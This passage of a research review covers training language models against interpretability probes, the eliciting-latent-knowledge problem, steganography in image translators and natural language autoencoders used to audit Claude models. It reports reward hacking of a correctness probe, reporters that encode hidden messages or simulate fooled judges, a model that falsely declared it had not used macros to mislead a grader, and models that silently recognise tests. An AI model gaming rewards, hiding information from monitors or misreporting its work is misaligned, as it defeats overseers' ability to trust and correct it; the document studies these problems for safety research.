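The probes still worked after training. When Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 replies, about 55% of the flagged false claims were resolved properly, whether the probes used the frozen copy's activations or the trained model's. The detection probes caught about 62% of false claims before training and 61% afterwards. The researchers conclude that training changed the model's behaviour more easily than its representations. They call this a first data point and accept that longer training might give a different result.

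Their evaluation was not fully independent of the reward, because Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and judged the final answers, using the same instructions. The researchers checked samples by hand. Still, if Gemini consistently labels a particular false claim as true, the probes will learn to do the same, the reward will encourage the claim, and the final score will count it as correct.

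### A correctness probe that failed as a reward

The Countdown probe worked well as long as the model didn't train on it. Using the probe to choose the best of 16 attempts at each puzzle raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. When the model answered only the half of the puzzles with the highest readings, it was right 98% of the time.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the reading the model's only reward. Over 100 training steps, the average reading rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. Accuracy held up for roughly the first 30 steps, so an early check would have found nothing wrong. In a second run, which began with a less capable model, accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

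The probe was trained on examples in which correct answers tended to follow tidy, methodical reasoning, so it learned to detect that style as well as correctness. The researchers counted seven signs of the style, such as numbered steps and the phrase "step by step". At least three of them appeared in 15% of attempts by a model trained on correct answers, but in every attempt by the model from the second run. By then, the style was almost unrelated to correctness. In one puzzle with a target of 25, the model set out its reasoning in this style but then multiplied 62 − 58 by 89 − 68, which equals 84.

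The researchers ran the probe on a separate copy of the model, but they replaced that copy with the latest version in every round, so it wasn't frozen in Goodfire's sense. Freezing the copy permanently might not have helped much, since a style that scores well on the probe would probably score well on the original copy too.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also argue that the training gave the probe's direction some control over the model's answers. When they repeated the pushing experiment on the failed model, it solved 25% of puzzles with a push along the probe's direction and 17% with a random push. But it solved 24% with no push, so most of the gap exists because the random push hurt performance. With a stronger push, the random direction did better than the probe's. These results are weak evidence that the probe's direction had become a cause of correct answers.

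They had better results when they limited the probe's influence. In one design, they multiplied the reading by the score from a program that checks the answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1, however high the reading. In another design, the program's score was the reward, but the model learned only from the four attempts with the highest readings out of every eight. Accuracy didn't collapse in either case, although the small gains over ordinary training weren't statistically reliable.

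A third design, which they did not test, uses the probe only for the baseline. The advantage of attempt i in a group of G attempts is

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}v_j$$

where r is the program's score and v is the probe's reading. An attempt's own reading doesn't appear in its own advantage, so the model can't gain by making it higher. All three designs need a program that can check the answers. Without one, a probe is most tempting as a reward and these safeguards aren't available.

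Goodfire's probes may have succeeded where this one failed for several reasons, but nobody has yet run an experiment to separate them. Goodfire's probes learned from more than 600,000 labelled replies, including many failed corrections, and the frozen copy of Gemma checked the text separately. The KL penalty was also heavier. Perhaps most importantly, a model can always earn some reward by admitting that it lacks a fact, whereas it has no honest way to earn a high reading on a number puzzle it can't solve.

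### The dispute over training on model internals

Models trained against detectors sometimes learn to avoid detection instead of becoming honest. Some writers therefore argue that developers should keep interpretability out of training altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, which defends an exception based on the design of the brain, quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the Most Forbidden Technique". He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, because they need interpretability to detect misbehavior.

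Both arguments depend on the value of a held-out measure, a test of honesty or accuracy that developers never use in training. If a probe reads "honest" after training that rewarded this reading, the model may have become honest, or the probe may have stopped working. A held-out measure can help developers tell which happened.

Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues for studying the technique before ruling it out. Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, points out that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Developers accept this for a model's outputs, and he sees no reason in principle why internals should be different. Some goals may be easier to specify with internals, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reasons rather than only because it is being watched. He doesn't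 know whether the technique would make advanced models safer on balance, and he thinks only research can settle the question.

One reply to Nanda argues that training on outputs differs from training on internals, because a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations, while one who trains on activations has nothing left to check. Nanda answers that training on some internals may leave others usable. If simple probes stop working, more complex ones or Activation Oracles might still work, and a probe for one concept might still work after training on another. He also doubts that there is much to lose at present, saying, "We don't have lie detectors that I trust."

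The reply's author also expects AI companies to adopt any useful technique unless somebody has shown that it makes models harder to interpret, and thinks that companies should instead have to show first that it doesn't. Nanda thinks that outside researchers could easily test this. He also expects the engineering effort to keep companies from using the technique in their largest models soon, but another participant estimates that the changes would take a few days.

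They also disagree about which gradient route is worse. Nanda worries more about a gradient that passes through the probe, because it specifies exactly how to change the reading. Another participant suspects that a reward is worse, because a loss term breaks only the probe it passes through, while a reward could teach the model a general habit that defeats many probes. The toxicity study offers a little evidence for the first half of this view, since the loss term mainly affected the probe used in training, but not for the second, since the preference training did no clear damage to other probes. Nanda replies that an ordinary reward model is much like a probe on a network's last layer, and that past training on reward models doesn't seem to have ruined interpretability. He would rather find out by experiment how easily a probe breaks.

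There is also disagreement about whether to retrain the probe during training. A probe retrained every 100 steps would keep up with changes in the model, so it would probably be more effective. But Nanda fears that this would push the model to become unreadable by any probe, whereas developers can probably still train a new probe after training with a fixed one. A critic replies that if a new probe can follow the first shift in a model's representations, new probes may well be able to follow later shifts too. Goodfire kept its probes fixed, so its results don't show which view is right.

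By July 2026, some researchers had taken the middle position that training on a model's internals is acceptable as long as other measures remain that are not correlated with the one used in training. This condition is hard to meet because two measures can be correlated in different ways. Training on one may degrade the other, or both may have missed the same cases from the start. If two detectors each miss 10% of false reports, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 10% still do when they miss the same reports.

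Measures that look different can still share the same errors. Wehner and Fritz trained ten toxicity probes on separate sets of examples, and the probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. But all ten learned from one classifier's labels, so they could all have learned its mistakes. Goodfire's probes and final evaluation both depend on Gemini, so they could share its mistakes too. A set of claims checked by human experts would have been a better held-out measure.

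Another view is that the risk depends on how well the probe captures the underlying feature. A model can lose a superficial sign of dishonesty and stay dishonest, but it can't easily change a feature it needs in order to deceive without also changing its behaviour. The Countdown probe clearly relied on something superficial, since it rewarded the look of careful reasoning. Developers can check for this weakness before training by removing the telltale words from the text, or by pushing the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the behaviour changes. Neither test guarantees that the probe will hold up under training, but the Countdown probe failed the second one before anyone used it as a reward.

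Even a good held-out measure protects developers only if they keep it out of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses this problem for the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. It warns that training can unintentionally put pressure on such a measure in many ways, and that evaluations based on it can then be badly misleading. A company that relies on held-out probes would therefore need to record every signal that entered training, including those used to select examples or choose between versions of a model.

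## Translators trained on human judgement

A probe needs labels for one property, but a translator that answers any question about a model's internal state needs labels for many. People can supply many of these labels by looking at the same situation as the model and writing down what they think is happening. But they can't label the most important cases, where the model represents something they have missed.

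*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this gap into a research problem, often called ELK. Latent knowledge here means facts a model has worked out and uses in its predictions but that don't appear in its output. The problem is to train a model to report those facts, whatever form they take inside it.

### The guarded diamond

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. A camera films the room, and an AI system operates the vault's machinery in ways too complicated for people to follow. The system's central part is a predictor, a network that takes the first part of a video and a planned sequence of actions and predicts the rest. People judge which predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions that lead to good-looking videos.

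The search may find a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video looks fine, so people approve the plan. But the predictor could hardly have forecast that picture without representing the screen, so the information people need is somewhere in its activations.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on easy cases, where people are confident of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones. To find out how this could fail, they model the predictor and the human judge as two Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and a probability rule for each. The predictor's net might have a variable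 for what is at each point in space, while the person's has a single variable for where the diamond is.

At least two kinds of reporter would do well on the easy cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It checks the points inside the vault and answers "no" if none of them contains the diamond. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer. When the thief puts up the screen, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe, which is a misreport.

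### A thousand training questions

Suppose developers train the reporter on 1,000 videos, asking whether the diamond is in the vault in each one. It is there in 700 videos, and people judge all of these correctly. They notice 250 of the 300 thefts, but a convincing fake deceives them in the other 50, so they judge 950 videos correctly in total. Assume that the predictor represents every theft and that the simulator predicts people's answers perfectly. The table also includes a reporter that always answers "safe".

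| Reporter | Matches with all 1,000 human labels | Matches with the 950 sound labels | Answers of "safe" | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 950 | 950 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 950 | 750 | 950 |
| Always "safe" | 750 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 |

If developers reward agreement with people, the simulator scores 50 points higher than the direct translator. The two would tie if developers could remove the 50 mistaken labels, so training on the remaining labels wouldn't favor either. Developers want to reward true answers, but they can't count them without knowing which 50 labels are wrong.

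Suppose they reward answers that make the outcome sound acceptable, perhaps by asking the diamond's owner how pleased she is with each report. The reporter that always answers "safe" then scores higher than the other two, and it doesn't need to read the predictor.

Human labels are a signal about accuracy because the reward depends on whether the answer matches what someone believes about the facts, whereas the owner's pleasure is a value signal that favours "safe" whatever the video shows. Human labels are still flawed, and their errors depend on what people can see. If nervous judges mistook 50 real diamonds for fakes, the simulator would copy those false alarms just as closely.

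An accuracy signal can still produce overly optimistic reports when a search uses them to choose plans. The search keeps only the plans that the reporter labels safe, which include the missed thefts but not the false alarms. In the example, 50 of the 750 plans that the simulator reports as safe, or about 7%, end in a theft. A more powerful search would raise that share by finding new ways to fool a person watching the camera.

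Ratings can also mix the two signals. Suppose an answer earns 1 for matching the judge's opinion and a bonus of b for being good news. If the judge will think the diamond is gone with probability p, the answer "gone" earns p on average and "safe" earns 1 − p + b. The reporter does better by answering "gone" only when

$$p>\frac{1+b}{2}$$

With no bonus, the threshold is 50%. With b = 0.2 it rises to 60%, and with b at 1 or more, reporting a theft is never the better choice.

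### Why training might favour the simulator

The simulator gains by copying people's mistakes, as the argument assumes, only when it can predict them. If the judges press the wrong button in 50 random cases, the simulator can't know which ones, and both reporters score about 950. Even when people have a recognisable weakness for a certain kind of fake, a false answer scores better than the true one only if the fake fools them more than half the time. If it fools them 30% of the time, the true answer still matches 70% of their labels.

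Christiano and colleagues think such errors could be made rare enough to train an honest reporter. Developers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another is better, train a critic to point out what the judges have overlooked, or recheck the few labels that influence the reporter most. The tolerable error rate depends on how fast the reporter learns. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, for instance, the error rate has to be well below one in 10,000.

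Most of the report therefore concerns the case where the direct translator and the human simulator do equally well in training. Here the argument also assumes that training will settle on whichever reporter is simpler or quicker to compute, which could be the simulator. Simulating a person takes a model of how people reason, which has a fixed size, while direct translation takes a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones, which may keep growing as the predictor becomes more complex.

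The report illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. Imaginary people see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and they think in terms of objects that move and collide. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the objects' size. The simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave, which grow more slowly. With large enough objects, the simulator is the shorter program. In practice it might be even shorter, because a predictor of scenes with people in them already has a model of people that the reporter could reuse.

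These premises describe a possible case, and the report doesn't claim that it is the usual one. The report uses a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for any consistent situation in which it fails. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would stay honest on hard ones. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, because they fear that one that works for today's systems could fail suddenly with more capable ones.

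A different objection is that each training update strengthens the computations that led to a rewarded answer in the current network, rather than comparing all possible reporters and picking the one with the highest score. If an early reporter relies on the predictor's variables for the diamond, 950 of the 1,000 labels will strengthen that reliance. Those updates won't strengthen a model of the judges' beliefs if the reporter isn't using one. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants without making that their main goal in life.

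People disagree about how widely this objection applies. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern considers reward the real target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments to settle the matter. That dispute is about what agents come to pursue, but a simulator can predict labels without pursuing anything. Training also pushes the reporter away from direct translation each time one of the 50 mistaken labels appears, and a reporter built from a language model can already predict what people would say. So the objection shows that the highest-scoring reporter isn't necessarily the one training produces, but it makes honesty likely only if training starts from a reporter that already reads the predictor's conclusions.

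Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, give some reason to doubt that translators start there. They tested a translator trained to answer questions from another model's activations, using six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. With activations from the language model Llama, the translator was right 64% of the time on average, and so was an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the original text and the question. With a second model, Ministral, the copy without activations did better, by 68% to 61%.

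These scores show that the questions could be answered without the activations, but not that the translator ignored what was in them. A more direct test found that when the translator had information that the other model lacked, it tended to make up answers from that information. It recovered the input and inferred answers from it, a shortcut similar to imitating a human judge.

### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

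One way to break the tie is to get labels that an ordinary observer couldn't provide. Suppose the vault's camera has 100 software flaws that a person could discover. Somebody who plans a theft around flaw 9 knows what happened, while an observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. If the planner labels the video, training penalizes a reporter that simulates the observer, but not one that simulates a more thorough person who checks all 100 flaws. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues see no guarantee that human understanding would keep up with what a predictor learns in training.

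The other way is to penalise some feature of the simulator besides its answers. Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which wrote the report, offered prizes for such ideas. The 197 proposals earned $274,000 in total. *ELK prize results* describes the main types and gives a counterexample to each.

Several entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's state. If two situations produce the same video but only one involves a theft, the simulator gives the same answer in both and the direct translator doesn't. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. If a person who saw the video would put the chance of theft at 10%, this reporter answers "stolen" one time in ten, depending on an irrelevant detail of the activations. Its answers change with the predictor's state, but the changes are unrelated to whether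 a theft occurred.

The team behind one such proposal replied that its version avoids this problem. It measures how the reporter's answers respond to the predictor's full probability distribution, after removing the changes that would also alter the predicted video. Adding random variation would pull the answers away from the labels, so an honest reporter should score better. But the team also found another weakness. A predictor that models people might already represent what a person would think if shown a given video. The reporter could copy its answers from that representation, and the measure would detect very little dependence on the video.

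Another popular idea was to make the reporter useful to a second AI system, which uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's activations or perform some other task. A simulator leaves out whatever people can't see, so its answers should help less than honest ones. But the reporter could pass on information in code, for example by using "The diamond is safe" for one internal state and "Yes, it's still there" for another. Developers can counter this by allowing only short, fixed answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other.

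In the Center's stronger counterexample, the reporter hides the code in its answers about facts that the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Dropping irrelevant questions like that one might not be enough, because the video also leaves open whether anybody has tampered with the camera, and the reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code. The Center gave these proposals prizes because the counterexample also assumes, pessimistically, that such a code is easy enough to compute. One winning team suggested penalising needless variety in the answers, but accepted that this doesn't solve the general problem.

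One proposal is to penalise a reporter when its answers jump between similar activations. Suppose a thief raises the screen in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the whole movement fits between two frames of video. The world has hardly changed since the ninth attempt, but the simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe". However, similar activations don't have to describe similar worlds. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses a fact, and an honest reporter's answer has to jump too.

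A reporter that needs the finished video also seems suspicious, since the predictor must work out where the diamond is before it can work out what the camera will show. The original report and several entrants therefore considered penalising reporters that use late activations or a large number of them. In their counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it, so a reporter penalised for using late activations will answer "safe".

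Other entrants wanted to keep the reporter honest as the predictor grows. Developers would start with a predictor so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer, then improve it in small steps and penalise large changes to the reporter. This fails if the predictor starts modelling the world in an entirely new way. The reporter then needs a new translation for that part, and simulating people may be easier than learning one. The reporter could end up honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor stores them.

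The counterexample to compression is less certain. The proposal has a network shrink the predictor's state so that it still supports answers to questions but no longer reveals what the video shows. In principle, the shortest summary would come from simulating people and storing only their conclusions. The simplest way to do this would be to go through every possible world, and the Alignment Research Center isn't sure this is feasible. It expects a real compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

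Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating people is much simpler and faster than translating directly. If that is false for real systems, a simple penalty on complexity or computing time might be enough, and several of the other proposals would probably help too. Nobody has measured the complexity or computing time of either approach for a large model. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that there is a solution that works in the worst case.

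### What feedback can't guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) replaced the informal game with theorems. Like the MASK benchmark, it counts an answer as honest if the answer matches what the system believes, even when the belief is wrong. For a capable enough system with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the true ones, so rewarding truth would reward honesty. Developers can't directly reward true answers about hidden facts, because their feedback depends only on what they can observe.

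In the formal model, Y is the true answer, E is the evaluator's opinion, and x is everything the system sees. The system earns 1 if its answer equals E and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, for some question,

$$\arg\max_y P(E=y\mid x)\;\neq\;\arg\max_y P(Y=y\mid x)$$

In other words, the system's best guess about the evaluator's opinion differs from its best guess about the truth. The first theorem states that if this happens during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest. A system is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every change in circumstances that the theorem considers. The proof is that the evaluator's opinion is the answer that earns the most reward, so an optimal system gives it. The 50 convincing fakes are an example of this case.

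The second theorem covers the case where the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. Rewarding truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator then favour the same behaviour throughout training. If the training method doesn't distinguish between systems that perform equally well, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. For example, an engineer might label every piece of code in the training set correctly but miss a subtle bug planted later, and a model that learned to predict the engineer's labels would miss it too.

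Proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score for reporting honest probabilities, don't solve this. They require knowing the true outcome, and they reward honesty only when they are applied. Developers want a system that keeps answering honestly after training, when its answers are no longer scored.

The paper's title overstates its result. The second theorem proves that training may produce a simulator but doesn't show how likely this is. It also applies only to methods that don't favour some equally successful systems over others. The penalties among the prize proposals are attempts to make training favour some of them, and anyone who thinks that training strengthens whatever computations a network already uses would say that real training already does. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables. This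 makes the setting easier by removing the mismatch between concepts that Christiano and colleagues considered a central difficulty, yet the problem still arises.

If a model learns to predict its evaluators, developers could try asking it to predict a better evaluator. Some of the prize entrants suggested this, and Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on a small scale in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. Their model checked a user's answers to one-digit additions. It received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong sum and s for accepting one, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. A label in the prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In the final test, the label described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, which the model had never seen in training.

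False agreement averaged 21.6% in this test, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the label. The lower average combines six runs that learned to follow the label with three that kept agreeing with users. The models trained without the label barely changed from the original model's rate of 47.4%. If the values of s were spread evenly, they averaged 1, so these models received the same average reward for accepting a wrong sum as for rejecting it. In that case, training favoured neither answer, and the habit of agreeing survived, much as the objection about reinforced computations would predict.

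In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on political articles with four labelled slants, then asked it for an unbiased article. Its output was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the drop.

Neither experiment required the model to go far beyond its training. If s was evenly spread, rejecting a wrong sum already earned more reward than accepting it in about half of the arithmetic training, so the model only had to treat the incorruptible evaluator like the stricter ones in its training. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample concerns a bigger step beyond training. A model trained on labelled evaluators may learn how the data for each label was produced, and no data came from an evaluator who sees everything.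 The model could still report that the diamond is safe when asked to answer for such an evaluator about the vault.

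## Translators trained to reconstruct or to match

Developers can also train a translator without anyone judging its answers. A reconstruction objective rewards translations from which a second network can rebuild the original, while a matching objective rewards translations that look like genuine examples of the target kind. Neither objective depends on truth or value, so neither obviously rewards a translator for making things look better than they are. Both have still produced misleading translations, first of images and more recently of activations.

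### Hidden photographs and missing tumours

CycleGAN, an image translator from 2017, combines the two objectives. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Two further networks, called discriminators, learn to tell real images from translated ones, which pushes F and G towards realistic output. The reconstruction part of the loss is

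$$\|G(F(x))-x\|+\|F(G(y))-y\|$$

and it is low when a trip there and back returns the original image.

Many photographs with different roof colours and trees fit the same map, so G should be unable to restore such details from a map, but it restored them almost perfectly. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed that area as plain grey, yet the rebuilt photograph had the dots in the right places.

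When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked empty. F had encoded the photograph's details in this pattern, and G had learned to decode them. Random noise of only three brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the rebuilt photograph almost as much as stronger noise did, and compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which alters the map on the scale that people notice, did little damage. G therefore relied mostly on the hidden pattern, so a good reconstruction was no evidence that the visible map contained the photograph's details.

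The matching objective can do more direct harm. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, translated brain scans from one type of MRI image to another. Half of their source images showed tumours, and they varied the share of target images with tumours from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. CycleGAN removed tumours from the scans when all the target images were healthy, and added tumours to healthy brains when all the target images showed them. Between these extremes, a separate classifier labelled more of the translated scans as having tumours as the share of target images with tumours rose.

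A simplified calculation shows how the choice of target images becomes a preference. Suppose the discriminator looks only at whether a scan shows a tumour. If a share t of the target images and a share s of the translated ones do, the best discriminator gives the two kinds of scan these probabilities of being real:

$$D(\text{tumour})=\frac{t}{t+s},\qquad D(\text{healthy})=\frac{1-t}{(1-t)+(1-s)}$$

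The translator's matching loss is −ln D, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a scan is a real target image. Let s be the share of translated scans that show tumours. If half the patients have tumours, a faithful translator has s = 0.5. If only 10% of the target images show tumours, D is then 0.17 for a scan with a tumour and 0.64 for a healthy-looking one. The loss is therefore 1.35 lower for a healthy-looking scan, regardless of the patient's actual condition. The training rewards healthy-looking scans as a value signal would, even though nobody rated health as desirable. This pressure stops only when s falls to 0.1, and by then the translator has erased at least 40 of every 50 tumours. A hospital could create this preference by accident if it collected its target images from healthy volunteers.

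The reconstruction loss may not prevent this, even though it requires translating the scan back to restore the tumour. Cohen and colleagues point out that the translator can encode the information it needs for the reverse translation, as it did in the maps. A scan could look healthy to a doctor and still contain a faint trace from which G can rebuild the tumour.

Of the three losses Cohen and colleagues compared, the least biased measures the pixel-by-pixel difference from the correct target image. It failed on tumours only when its training images contained none. But it had the advantage of matched pairs of images, while CycleGAN had to turn a balanced collection into an unbalanced one. The classifier that counted the tumours was also only 80% accurate. They advise doctors not to interpret translated scans directly. A later method, *StegoGAN* (2024), aims to avoid adding realistic but spurious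 details when something in the source has no counterpart in the target collection.

### From activations to text and back

Natural language autoencoders apply the reconstruction objective to a language model's activations. One copy of the model, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer, receives a prompt with the activation in place of one word and writes a description of the activation. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only that description and rebuilds the activation from it. This copy ends at the layer the activation came from.

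Training begins with a supervised stage, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense about activations. The researchers cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would use to predict the next words. They gave Claude the text but not the activations, so its answers were educated guesses. The verbalizer learned to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses.

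In the second stage, the verbalizer writes descriptions z of an activation h, and each description earns the reward

$$r=-\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The verbalizer learns from this reward through a policy gradient. The reconstructor trains at the same time, to reduce the same error, so it isn't a frozen copy and can adapt to whatever the verbalizer writes.

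A KL penalty keeps the verbalizer's word choices close to those it made after the supervised start. Šekrst and Geld (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the penalty guards against descriptions that the reconstructor can exploit but people can't understand. In early runs without the supervised start, some descriptions did turn into garbled text while the reconstructions improved.

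Researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor scores 0 if it always outputs this average and 1 if it is perfect. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The FVE typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial supervised training, and 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished autoencoders for three Claude models.

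### Useful themes and false details

Anthropic used these descriptions to audit Claude models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

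In another audit, Claude Mythos Preview used macros in a program despite an instruction not to, then added a line declaring that it had used none, the kind of misreport auditors hope to catch. The descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never raised the possibility itself. The share rose when the researchers pushed the activations towards the idea of being tested, and stayed the same or fell when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that an internal state which merely tracked how artificial a prompt looks would respond the same way. The descriptions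 seem to reflect something connected with testing, but these experiments can't establish that it is a belief about being tested.

A harder trial used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that the researchers had trained to exploit the errors of reward models and hide that it was doing so. AI auditors with the descriptions could find the root cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of those errors.

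Many of the details in the descriptions are false. When Claude Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the passage never mentioned. About 64% of the claims that model's translator made about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several points in the text.

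They also tested whether the reconstructor could serve as a fact-checker. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones. This suggests that training should gradually favour true claims, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that false claims about the text became more common as reconstruction improved.

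In the deletion test, false claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones did. From this, Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right activation, and that true claims do better only because they tend to be the closest.

### Carthage and the false start

The supervised start relies on another model's guesses, so any bias in those guesses might persist through the later training. In 2026, researchers tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using Anthropic's training code and changing only the text Claude wrote for the supervised start. With ordinary guesses, their autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.70.

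They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. After the initial supervised training, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. Reinforcement learning ran for about 780 iterations and removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100. The researchers then asked Claude to weave a love of Carthage into the guesses, to make it harder to separate from the content. One guess compared an unfinished list to Carthage's merchant networks. The share of descriptions that referred to Carthage fell to 9% within 100 iterations and to 0.6% within 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage by name, and neither expressed any affection for it.

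For the last experiment, Claude wrote statements that were related to the text but false. For example, it described an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art as claiming that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims that the trained verbalizers made about 1,000 new texts.

| Claude's text for the start | FVE after the start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after the start | Plausible claims at the end |
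|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder with the false start learned to reconstruct almost as well as the ordinary one, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Training made its claims very slightly more truthful and the ordinary autoencoder's considerably less truthful.

The researchers suggest two reasons why such poor descriptions work so well. First, even when told to invent everything, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word carries much of the information. An autoencoder trained only on what the guesses said about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary with the text in regular ways that the reconstructor can learn to decode.

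The formula for training with a KL penalty helps to explain the difference between praise and falsehood. For a fixed reconstructor, the relative odds of two descriptions at the optimum are

$$\frac{\pi^*(z_1)}{\pi^*(z_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(z_1)}{\pi_0(z_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z_2)\|^2-\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z_1)\|^2}{\beta}\right)$$

where π₀ is the verbalizer after the supervised start. If a true description and a false one rebuild the activation equally well, the exponential is 1 and their odds don't change. A verbalizer that starts out writing the false one nine times as often will still do so at the end.

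Praise for Carthage costs something, because a description has a limit of 150 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the praise takes up room that useful words could fill. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, set β to 0.01 in their own training. At that setting, praise that raised the error by 0.03 would have its relative odds cut to a twentieth. (These figures are only illustrative, since the training algorithm rescales the rewards and the reconstructor keeps changing.)

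The objective therefore removes sentiment that doesn't help reconstruction, but it doesn't enforce truth. A habit of describing trouble mildly is less likely to survive simply because the starting examples contained it. The researchers didn't test sentiment that does help reconstruction, though. Suppose the starting text always called hairline cracks "cosmetic" and deep ones "manageable". Both words are reassuring, but they vary with the activations, so the reconstructor could use them to tell the two kinds of crack apart. Nothing in the formula would lead training to remove them, and if they reduced the error by 0.03, it would make them 20 times more likely. The false start is the nearest evidence, since false statements that varied with the text did survive.

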